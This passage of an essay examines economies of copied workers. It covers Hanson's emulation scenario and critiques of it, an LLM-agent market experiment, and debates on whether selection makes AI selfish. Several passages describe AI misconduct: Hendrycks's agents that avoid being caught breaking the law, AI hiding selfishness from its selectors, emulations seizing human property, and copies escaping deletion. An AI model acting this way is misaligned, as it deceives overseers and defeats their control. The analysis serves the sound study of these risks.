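A copied team needs less time to settle in than a single copied worker, because its members already know one another. Hanson expects firms to usually copy whole teams. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, describes firms copying a successful team as many times as they need. Caplan, who rejects much of the book, agrees that copying teams would help productive firms displace weaker ones.

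Copying a whole team works best when a firm needs more of exactly what that team does. If a team of ten engineers and two salespeople works well but the firm needs only more sales, copying the team gives it ten engineers it has no use for. Hanson also expects copied teams to quickly develop their own cultures, so 500 copies of one team would not stay identical.

Private life makes copying harder. Hanson notes that a copied team keeps its friendships but not its neighbourhood, so its members must either move to a new space that looks like the old one or share the original with other copies of themselves. Fitch raised the case of an emulation who is more successful than her husband. If employers want more copies of her than of him, some of her copies will remember being married but have no husband.

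How often firms copy teams would depend on the market. In what Hanson calls mass labour markets, where employers need huge numbers of workers for similar jobs, teams would start together, almost never break up, socialise mostly among themselves and retire together. In niche markets, where employers need only a few of each kind of worker, colleagues would come and go at different times, much as they do now.

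Large clans would tend to supply the mass markets. If ten million emulations answer customers' questions, a clan with 20% of those jobs must have at least two million members. A clan of 50,000 could not fill that many jobs, but it could still dominate a niche, where high training costs per worker protect it from rivals.

### Spurs

A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired to a much slower speed. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in his economy, with many tasks lasting about one subjective hour. He estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Much of the saving presumably comes from not paying for rest. An emulation that works 12 hours a day also needs hardware for the other 12, while a spur copied from a rested worker can start at once and stop when the task is done.

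Fitch describes a plumber who makes 100 spurs in the morning and sends each to a different job. In the evening, the one who had the most useful day carries on, and the other 99 retire. The clients get 100 days of plumbing, but the plumber who continues has learned from only one of them. The other spurs can leave notes, though a note about an unusual boiler is less useful than having repaired it. A firm would therefore use spurs for routine work and keep longer-lived workers for jobs where experience matters.

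Spurs can also keep secrets. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed virtual room that releases only a single yes or no. Suppose a firm wants to sell itself without showing its accounts to a competitor. The buyer and the seller each send in a spur. The seller's spur shows the accounts to the buyer's spur, who says whether the price is fair. Both spurs then end. The buyer gets a judgement from someone who thinks as he does, and learns nothing else about the accounts.

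### Why a firm would not be all clones

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines Google with a million AI versions of its star engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer. Hanson expects firms to combine copies of different people. He thinks work teams would be alike in age and similar social features but varied in where they get their information and how they think. Colleagues of the same age may find it easier to get along, while two copies of the same person would share blind spots.

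He also expects each social setting to include only one member of any clan, which would avoid awkward relations between copies. A firm could still draw its workers from very few clans. If it made 10,000 copies of a team of ten people from ten different clans, it would have 100,000 workers, and no team would include two members of the same clan.

Mixed teams also make favouritism easier to control. A human manager who favours relatives has only a few to choose from, but a John in charge of hiring could fill every vacancy with Johns. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would cause more trouble than family nepotism does now, and that firms would need strong rules against it. He also expects it to make expert advice less reliable. A John who certifies a bridge designed by another John has a reason to overlook mistakes, and might not notice them even if he tried.

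Hanson had made a broader version of this argument on Overcoming Bias in about 2013, before the book came out. Some futurists were excited that copies might cooperate perfectly in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Hanson replied that modern economies already give up a good deal of cooperation on purpose. Strong family clans work well together, but they discourage their members from moving to new cities and jobs and from dealing fairly with outsiders, so industrial societies had to weaken clans. He expected firms and cities of emulations to be similarly wary of clans that cooperated too closely.

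In the preceding post, *Beware Extended Family*, he explained that clans organised production, marriage, politics, war, law and insurance in most farming societies. An industrial economy needs people to trust firms, cities and nations instead. *Kinship Systems, Cooperation and the Evolution of Culture* (Enke 2017) offers some support for this. It found that people from societies with historically looser family ties trust and cooperate more widely. This is a correlation, so wide trust might instead have loosened family ties.

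Evidence from family firms is closer to the workplace. Research summarised in ECGI's *family firms and the employee talent gap* found that employees' average IQ rose when an outsider replaced a family chief executive, compared with firms that stayed under family control. In an experiment, high-achieving students at the University of Copenhagen were less interested in applying to family firms, even when the job and pay were the same.

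Part of this would not carry over to emulations, because a newly made copy of a John is exactly as able as the John it came from, while a chief executive's nephew may be much less able than his uncle. The loss would instead come from putting a John who is a superb salesman in charge of accounts. The students' reluctance seems more likely to carry over, because members of other clans would also avoid a firm where Johns get the promotions.

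This argument is in some tension with the rest of Hanson's account. He wants clans to be strong enough to finance training, answer for their members and bargain over pay, but too weak to capture the firms that employ them. Yet he also describes them buying shares in those firms. A clan with 20% of the shares and 20% of the staff would be well placed to ignore a rule against nepotism. If the most closely cooperating groups won, as Shulman expected, such rules would be even harder to maintain.

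A firm could easily enforce rules that limit each clan to a tenth of its managers or forbid any John to audit another, because everyone would recognise a John. It would be much harder to catch the Johns and the Marias agreeing to promote each other. Hanson expects such shifting coalitions to dominate the politics of many firms and to make lobbying and changing course expensive.

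## What would competition among copies favour?

In the examples so far, the lawyers who win the market are either cheaper than their rivals or better at the job. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that their values would matter too, meaning all their preferences, desires and moral convictions. If some people's values lead them to make more copies, and the copies share those values, the values spread. Other writers agree that competition would change what the workers are like, but disagree about how.

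### Hanson's argument about values

Values can spread this way among humans too. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. If all their children kept the faith and had equally large families, Hutterites would eventually outnumber everyone else. But children take many years to grow up and often reject their parents' values, and the world changes in the meantime. Hanson thought evolution was too slow to keep up with these changes, but that copying would let it catch up.

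One reason is that a copy starts with exactly the values of the original, whereas a child only partly resembles its parents. Another is that emulations can buy their own reproduction, often with borrowed money. Lenders would choose the borrowers most likely to repay, and Hanson expected them to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would work hard for little money and adapt to whatever a job required. He thought lenders would make values change faster than blind evolution could, because lenders can look ahead.

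He concluded that competition would favour the lineages with the highest long-term return on everything they spend money on, including copies, training and leisure. A lineage is one emulation and all the copies descended from it.

Suppose three lineages each start with 100 units of wealth. Members of the first dislike being copied and spend most of their income on comforts, and their wealth grows by 5% a year. Members of the second make a copy whenever they expect it to earn more than it costs, and their wealth grows by 20% a year. Members of the third love being around copies of themselves and make them whether or not there is work for them. They are the most numerous at first, but they lose 10% of their wealth every year. After 20 years, the first lineage has 265 units, the second has 3,834 and the third has 12.

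Hanson didn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. They would give up comforts that did nothing for their work, but they would still take a holiday if it improved their work enough to cover its cost. He thought the desire for children would be especially hard to change, even though children would be a poor investment when adult copies could offer new perspectives more cheaply.

Hanson also expected a more relaxed attitude to death to spread. Suppose a new copy has a one in ten chance of earning 50 times its cost, and otherwise runs out of money and loses its hardware. On average it returns five times its cost, but many people would refuse because they would see failure as death. Others might think it no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened after the copying.

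In a footnote, he added that emulations would come to value the returns from any short period roughly logarithmically. Someone with logarithmic values gains as much from doubling her wealth as she loses from halving it, so she avoids staking everything at once. If a lineage bets all its wealth each year, with equal chances of tripling it or cutting it to a tenth, its average gain is 55% a year. But one win and one loss leave it with 30% of what it had. If 100 copies each bet a hundredth of the wealth independently, the lineage will almost certainly gain. Competition would therefore favour copies who take risks with their own lives but are careful with the lineage's wealth.

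Hanson thought values might change very fast. Whether they would depends on how rare the favoured values are at first and how large an advantage they bring. If one emulation in a million has them, and they make a lineage grow 3% more in each round of copying, emulations with those values would make up half the population after about 470 rounds. With a 20% advantage, it would take about 76. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of competing AI types, where selection can take many human generations if the fastest-growing type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The change would be much faster if lenders could recognise the one emulation in a million.

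The supply of new values might run out sooner. At first, competition only selects among the values that the scanned people already have. Once copies of the few people with the most extreme values have won, further change depends on how far their values drift with age or under hard conditions. Hanson noted that investors might speed this up with drugs or even torture, restarting from the same point each time. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary.

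His forecast of very low wages depends on this argument. Few capable people today would work for bare subsistence, so if values stayed the same, wages might stop falling while still well above the cost of hardware.

### Would owners copy the most docile people?

Hanson's book often reasons that emulations will do something because humans do it. In his Econlib review, Caplan objected that Hanson also expects owners to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. Caplan thought owners would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If so, most of Hanson's details about how emulations live would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

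Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't use pain to motivate their emulations. Hanson's book points out that employers in modern industry hardly ever do so, which suggests that pain doesn't work well. Caplan answered that free workers would quit. Fear of execution was a powerful motivator even for Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit. If he is right, how owners treat emulations depends largely on whether the emulations can leave.

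The workers' character would also matter to humans. Emulations could live through thousands of years of their own time in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be around 40%. This implies about 100 generations a year. But he expected selection for docility to make emulations harmless.

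In the comments under the review, Hanson wrote that controlling workers isn't always easy, and told one reader to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies. Another reader suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working.

Caplan's prediction of docile workers is most convincing for routine work. A docile clerk is easy to manage, but a docile lawyer may concede too much in a negotiation, and a docile engineer may not tell her boss a bridge is unsafe. The prediction also depends on who chooses the copies. An owner who keeps everything an emulation earns will want obedience. A lender needs a borrower who can find work, bargain over pay and manage money, all of which take initiative. Caplan's docile workers fit an economy in which humans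 own the emulations, while Hanson's more independent ones fit one in which emulations run their own affairs.

### Minds stripped down to work

Hanson's book allows for small tweaks to emulated minds, such as weakening the desire for sex. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that employers would go much further in altering the minds they had chosen. A simulated stimulant could act on one part of the brain, with no body to harm, and the employer could restore a saved copy if anything went wrong. Employers could also control their workers' reward centres, the parts of the brain that make an activity feel worth doing. Workers might then never want to think about anything except their task.

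Alexander saw this as a step towards an "ascended economy", which keeps growing but no longer serves any human purpose. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Software could replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, raising profits each time. Software-run funds could then buy the company, and it could end up selling batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other software-run companies. If every company were like this, the economy would still grow, but nobody would benefit.

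He raised doubts about his own idea in a later Slate Star Codex post, *Ascended Economy?*. The first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones sell to humans or to companies that do. Humans also provide the first investment. An economy without them would need a closed loop, such as one firm that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce more steel. He thought such loops would form only by accident. But if 100 companies stood between a mine and the final customer, and each departed slightly from what its customer wanted, the mine might do something of little use to anyone. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

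Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* that many of the traits Alexander expected employers to remove are useful. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities outside the immediate task. Workers who build good relationships with colleagues often do better than those who focus only on the job, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson therefore thought it would make more sense to adapt these traits than to discard them. He gave Alexander as an example. Alexander wrote long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress his other interests would make him much more productive.

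This reply is stronger for Hanson's longer-lived workers than for his spurs. Spurs would do most of the work, but they start rested and end after about an hour, so they have little use for breaks, friendships or plans for next year. A longer-lived worker still needs these, because someone has to learn the job, deal with colleagues and notice when a task is no longer worth doing. An employer could keep that worker much as she is and give the simulated stimulant only to her spurs. Hanson also limited his claim to the early emulation era and offered no assurances about the long term.

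In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) had already described where a longer process might lead. In his scenario, engineers learn to separate parts of emulated minds and connect them to parts of others. An emulation first hires a specialist service to do its arithmetic because the service does it better. Later it hires others to put its thoughts into words, and then to make decisions about its own life. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. In the end there may be a great deal of intelligent activity but no conscious being whose welfare matters, which Bostrom compares to an uninhabited society.

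He allowed that human-sized minds might remain the most efficient. If an arithmetic module works well only with a language module made to fit it, and both must fit the part that makes decisions, it may be better to keep all three together. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be a good design only for brains that cannot exchange their parts.

In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom pointed out that people joke, dance and play partly because doing so helped their ancestors. Some of this behaviour shows off qualities that are hard to observe directly, as a peacock's tail does. Copies might have less reason to show off these qualities, since employers would already know what each new copy can do.

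Bostrom presented these scenarios as reasons for doubt about where evolution leads, not as predictions. The outsourcing scenario also requires a better understanding of the brain than Hanson assumes. In 1994, Hanson wrote that once people could split off parts of minds or merge copies, the era he was describing would be over and many of his conclusions might no longer apply.

### Shulman's superorganisms

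Caplan and Alexander focused on the character of individual workers. Shulman expected competition to favour superorganisms because their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves would give them large practical advantages.

People work badly when they are tired, bored or distracted, so a superorganism could gain an advantage by saving each emulation regularly, finding the moment when it was working best and starting all its spurs from there. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, but he stressed that copies who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape than face deletion.

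Mass experiments could improve the workers further. A superorganism could run a clan's search for the best trainee on thousands or millions of copies, using the best from each round to start the next and deleting the others. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Some discoveries would work only on copies of the same mind, so competitors could not benefit from them.

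The superorganism, like a clan, would have to limit copying to recover the cost of its experiments. Copies who shared the group's aims would limit copying voluntarily, whereas other developers would need patents, contracts and courts to enforce limits.

All this requires the copies to keep the same aims. Shulman proposed thoroughly testing a saved emulation's loyalty, including in staged situations, and then resetting the copies to that version often enough that their values had no time to drift.

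Shulman thought some people might already have attitudes suited to a superorganism. He cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman noted that this question concerns a person's own successor, while a superorganism also needs members who will die for other copies. But he pointed out that an emulation that cared equally about its two copies would want them to care equally about each other, and so would have a reason to strengthen their loyalty.

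He also described a war in which either side could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own members. People who cared about their own survival would be horrified by those odds. A superorganism could replace its losses using captured resources, so it might be willing to attack.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations could get most of the economic gains through property, contracts and trade. Before its creation, a copy could agree to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Some selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group. Emulations would already need property rights to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, so applying those rights within a clan would cost little more.

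Hanson also doubted that shared values could hold very large groups together. Values match more closely within one person's brain than within a family, and within a team than within a nation. As parts of a large organisation adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences can take a lot of resources. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson added that evolution has already made humans good at forming loyal teams, so making them even better at it might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

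His other objection was that a workforce built from a single version, replaced again and again, would innovate less. Copies who specialise learn different things, and what they learn may not be easy to combine in one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Suppose a fresh copy works 20% faster than one who has been running for weeks, but has to spend part of each eight-hour day reading about what happened before. Resetting gets more done as long as the reading takes less than an hour and 20 minutes. It would suit a copy who checks unrelated invoices, but not one who has spent months learning how a difficult client thinks.

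Shulman partly answered this by suggesting that a new version be saved after a copy had learned what a task required. But a superorganism with 1,000 kinds of job would then have 1,000 saved versions, each with its own experiences. It would have to retest the loyalty of every one after each update, which is the kind of burden Hanson had in mind.

Hanson's argument is better when applied to ordinary business under working law, because an owner who controls the hardware can switch off a copy at the agreed time, whether or not it is willing. Shulman's case is stronger where nobody can enforce a contract, as in a war or when pirates steal copies. Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker doing similar jobs would find it easier to share values and would coordinate somewhat better as a result, but he saw no reason for this to spread to whole societies.

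### Growth without anyone wanting it

A lineage of copies can grow even if none of its members wants it to. Suppose a company has two software accountants, one that wants to be copied many times and one that cares only about keeping tidy accounts. If the second earns more, the company will buy more copies of it. The first accountant's wish to be copied will increase its numbers only if it leads to better work or if the accountants themselves decide how many copies to make.

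Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each market contained 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Over 25 rounds, the agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one that used a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

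One version of the market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another version had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. At the starting average of 309 tokens a question, an agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, agents averaged 160 tokens a question, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%.

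That market favoured cheap agents. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but also more expensive, so the market favoured inaccurate agents even though it did not reward wrong answers. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this version, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed agents at random, in which accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. The rewording may therefore have encouraged agents to show more of their working, which would explain part of the rise to 94% but not the fall to 10%. The experiment is convincing evidence that selection can change workers who have no wish to survive or multiply. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine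 times out of ten. The danger is greater in jobs where customers cannot easily check the answers.

### Breeding or natural selection?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that similar pressures would eventually make AI systems dangerous. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

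Hendrycks expected the most successful agents to be selfish, meaning they would spread their own kind at others' expense. An agent can do this without intending to. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that behave this way leave more descendants.

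Hendrycks compared a business agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and sometimes has an extra profitable option. If companies copy whichever agent earns more, the second may spread, even if no company set out to encourage crime. He thought competition would also push companies to let agents make more decisions with less supervision, leaving fewer chances to notice lawbreaking.

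In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek and obedient dogs because breeders keep aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction and which traits they select for. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to release and copy. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want aggressive AI.

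They also argued that AI evolves less like animals than Hendrycks suggested. Companies borrow ideas from one another, and engineers redesign whole systems at once, so lines of descent become tangled. Competition also doesn't always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and a crash can ruin a company.

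The comparison with airlines answers only part of Hendrycks's argument. Passengers can choose a safer airline and have good reason to, because they will be on the plane. But when a firm uses a software salesman that deceives customers, the firm gains and the customers lose. Boudry and Friederich note that liability laws could change that, though only if victims and courts can find out what happened would those laws work. They also acknowledge that an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but reply that it would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to, so the hiding doesn't explain where the selfishness came from.

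Domestication also helps explain the disagreement between Hanson and Caplan. Boudry and Friederich call a population feral when it regains control of its own reproduction. By that definition, Hanson's emulations, who borrow money and buy their own copies, would be feral from the start, while Caplan's would be domesticated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar prediction to Caplan's about AI. It argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and prone to flattery, so the danger is that they will confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

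Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction and choose what to select for, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve their own designs, instead of waiting for useful mutations. It recommends that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

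In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought the world was further from an ecosystem scenario than the three researchers suggested. They replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions against serious or irreversible harm. Human control would also be harder to keep if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that the traits of future systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants, and suggests that this process would differ radically from biological evolution.

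Selection in an economy of copied workers could fall somewhere between selective breeding and natural selection. Human owners might approve every new copy but look only at its price and earnings. They would then control which workers were copied without choosing most of the traits that spread, much as the market that charged for tokens ended up with agents that could barely do arithmetic.

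## What changes if the workers are AI models?

Every worker in Hanson's economy begins as a scan of a person who already has a career, values and an opinion about being copied. An AI model has no such past; a developer trains it, owns it and sets the price of its work. These differences change how copied workers learn and who receives their earnings.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel describes a firm that copies its staff and managers and merges what the copies learn into a central model. The firm spends heavily on computing for its biggest decisions and trains cheap specialists for routine work. By December 2026 companies were doing much of this in some form, but merging on the scale he imagines was still an assumption.

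### Copying the managers

Companies already copy AI workers whenever they need more. The developer runs the same trained model on many computers at once, and a customer who wants fifty agents instead of five sends more requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* (2026), the product page for a model released in June 2026, describes agents that work for days at a time, delegate to sub-agents and check their own work.

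Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, so he depends on 30,000 middle managers and gets only a filtered version of what they know. In the firm Patel imagines, copies of an AI Pichai fill all 30,000 posts, and also review code, answer customers and handle negotiations. Patel argues that this would remove the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's.

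Copies of one manager would start with the same judgement but would soon have different information. Suppose one copy runs advertising, another runs maps, and both want the same 10,000 chips. After months of reading about its own department, each may honestly conclude that the chips would earn more there. Although the copies have the same aims, the firm would still have to work out which one is right. Patel also concedes that the problem would get worse at the top, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing.

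He also assumes that the first excellent worker already exists. His AI engineers match Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer in tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. A good enough scan of Dean's brain would include that knowledge, but a model would have to acquire something equivalent in training. Cheap copying doesn't make that training easier.

### Merging what the copies learn

Hanson's plumber sends out 100 spurs in the morning and keeps the direct experience of only one. Patel's central model, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies, absorb what they all learned from every customer and engineering decision, and then send out better copies. He compares this to Tesla's self-driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers.

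AI models in 2026 mostly learn differently. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and developers normally leave them unchanged while customers use the model. Anything a copy learns on the job stays in its context window, the text it can process at once, or in notes saved elsewhere. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists a context window of a million tokens and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which Anthropic released in November. Each new copy therefore starts without information about events after June unless someone supplies it.

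Copies can pass a good deal of information to each other in notes. Suppose 1,000 copies each write a 2,000-token note at the end of the day. That makes two million tokens, twice what a copy could read at once, so someone has to cut the notes by half. At $8 per million tokens, having all 1,000 copies read the shortened notes once would cost $8,000. Anthropic charges much less for text that its computers have already processed and stored, $0.20 per million tokens according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). At that rate, the reading would cost about $200.

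But notes, like the restaurant chain's recipes, are a poor way to pass on some skills. A copy can easily write down that a client is closing its Leeds office, but it would find it much harder to explain how to tell from small hesitations that a customer is about to cancel. To pass on a skill like that, the firm would probably have to change the model's weights.

Patel suggests that the central model could learn from written summaries, from the patterns of numbers that models use internally, or from precise edits to its weights. Summaries are already routine, but the other methods are far from ready to combine the experience of a whole company. Training a model on new material can damage its existing abilities. Different copies also learn conflicting lessons. If a discount won customers in one city and lost money in another, the central model has to work out why before it tells every salesperson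 what to do.

In a footnote, Patel gives a reason to keep some of the old limits. He says that having to communicate in separate tokens may force models to compress what they know into useful insights, just as good leaders make people keep things simple. This conflicts somewhat with his claim that there would be almost no miscommunication, because a compressed message leaves things out.

Developers may get part of the way to Patel's merging by training models on users' reactions. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as the first clear technical area in which developers that keep their weights private could dominate. It is much less than merging, since a developer can train on a million customer ratings without any copy passing on what it knows. It also may not help the firm that employs the copies. If two rival law firms rent the same model and the developer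 trains it on both firms' work, each firm's work improves the other's AI lawyers.

### Expensive decisions and cheap specialists

In the firm Patel describes, a role costs as much as the computing it uses, so the expensive roles are those where more thinking keeps improving the results. The AI chief executive, which has $100 billion of computing a year, might simulate how regulators and competitors would respond if the firm bought eBay, then use its last five minutes of data-centre time to compare 1,000 other strategies.

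Prices in late 2026 suggest what that budget would buy. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output and, according to TrustList, writes 98 tokens a second. One copy writing without a break would therefore cost about $14 an hour, not counting the cost of the tokens it reads, which is cheap for a good engineer. At that rate, $100 billion would keep about 800,000 copies writing for a year.

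Whether AI workers would make better decisions depends on how well the firm can test their ideas. A programmer benefits from writing 1,000 versions of a piece of code because she can run each one and see which works. But 1,000 simulations of a regulator all rely on the same model's assumptions about regulators. If those assumptions are wrong, the chief executive will repeat the same mistake 1,000 times and may become more confident in it.

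For ordinary work, Patel expects the firm to use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model costs less to run and keeps much of the larger one's ability. He imagines a distilled data-centre operator with a deep understanding of every component in the building. He thinks such specialists would differ more in skills than in factual knowledge, because facts take up little space in a model. Llama-7B, an early small model, already contained more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has.

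Developers now sell models at very different prices. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna. OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs 80 times as much as Luna. A firm can have Astra plan a project, Sol write most of the code and Luna summarise the documents. The cheaper model may perform almost as well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

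This resembles the division of labour in Patel's firm, except that Sol and Luna are cheap generalists rather than the narrow experts he expected. OpenAI credited their low prices to better ways of running the models and reusing stored text, so the prices alone are not evidence of distillation. If generalists keep getting cheaper, firms will have less reason to train a separate model for each job.

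### The drop-in remote worker

Patel describes firms after AI can do almost any job. Aschenbrenner focuses more on when a company could first hire an AI model as it would a remote employee. *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place*, a summary of his essay, describes a worker that reads the company's documents, uses its software tools, messages colleagues and spends hours or days on a project.

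Aschenbrenner reached his date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in what he called effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* explains that he expected each of the two to add half an order of magnitude a year, slightly more than tripling, so effective compute would grow tenfold each year. His best guess was that it would grow by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, from GPT-4 to 2027, about as much as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

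Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. A model that has to answer at once may fail at a problem it could solve step by step, and one that can only chat cannot fix a spreadsheet. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents.

The weakest step in these forecasts is the one from computing power to employment. Researchers can estimate how much computing went into a model, but another equally large increase may not add as much useful skill as the last one did.

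Aschenbrenner's timetable looks good so far, with a year still to go. Anthropic sells agents for projects that last days, and when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president declared an "AGI era". A company president has an interest in making that claim, but the product is close to the one Aschenbrenner described.

The "drop-in" part has held up less well. In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 18% named fitting a model into existing systems as a difficulty in deployment, about the same share as the 17% who said that models didn't perform well enough. A new employee can usually ask where the files are and start work, but many companies still have to build connections before an agent can do the same.

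The consultancy BCG advises companies to redesign their work around agents. Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025), in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, describe a firm run by an AI chief executive, with a lead agent for each department and specialised agents below them. They said in October 2025 that no such firm existed, and that they didn't know whether the first would arrive in five years or 15. They expected the first such firms to appear in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, because those industries need little physical work.

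BCG compared a coding agent at $9 an hour with human programmers at $30 to $75. Hourly rates are a poor basis for comparison, since an agent may need more or fewer hours for the same job and someone has to check the result. BCG also sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, which gives it a reason to make the threat sound urgent. Its list of obstacles is more useful. Agents would have to coordinate with one another, keep track of company records, and deal with banks, regulators and customers, and a human would still have to sign the contracts.

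A firm could also automate without using anything like a digital employee. An insurer might automate claims reading one year and payments the next, and later use software to choose the next task to automate. Its human managers would have less and less to do, although no single system had replaced any of them. The firm would have no star worker to copy, and its advantage would lie in how it had arranged thousands of small tasks. A large company with good records of what had worked would be well placed to repeat that arrangement elsewhere.

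### How models differ from emulations

| | Emulation | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of skill | One person's brain and everything that person had learned | Training on material from a great many people |
| Modification | Owners can choose, train and restart it, but can barely edit it | Anyone who has the weights can retrain it |
| Self-ownership | It might own itself and keep its wages, if the law allowed | A company owns it and keeps the money |
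| Consent to copying | The person can refuse or set terms | The owner decides |
| Effect of experience | It learns, drifts away from other copies and grows inflexible | Its weights stay the same until someone retrains it |

Some of these differences come from the technology and others from the law. Lukic and colleagues note that no jurisdiction recognises AI systems as legal persons, so a model cannot own itself or sign a contract. A country could treat emulations the same way, and Caplan expects humans to own them. The difference in consent is harder to remove. An emulation's wage cannot fall below the lowest pay it will accept, but nobody needs a model's agreement to copy it.

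In Hanson's scenario, lenders have to find people with useful values among those who already exist, but an AI developer can try to train those values into a model and start again if the result is poor. Competition can therefore select among training methods as well as finished workers.

Models also change on a different schedule from emulations. A clan of emulations would drift apart gradually as its members had different experiences, while copies of a model stay much more alike until the developer replaces them. Vonk notes that Fable 5.2 arrived only two months after Fable 5.1. When a firm moves its 500 software accountants to the new version, the whole accounts department starts working differently on the same day.

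Today's models already keep returning to one tested state, as the copies in Shulman's superorganism would. A developer tests a model before release, and each new task starts from the same weights. Models lack the devotion to a group that he thought emulations would need for this, but their owner can end one session and start another.

### Where brain emulation stands

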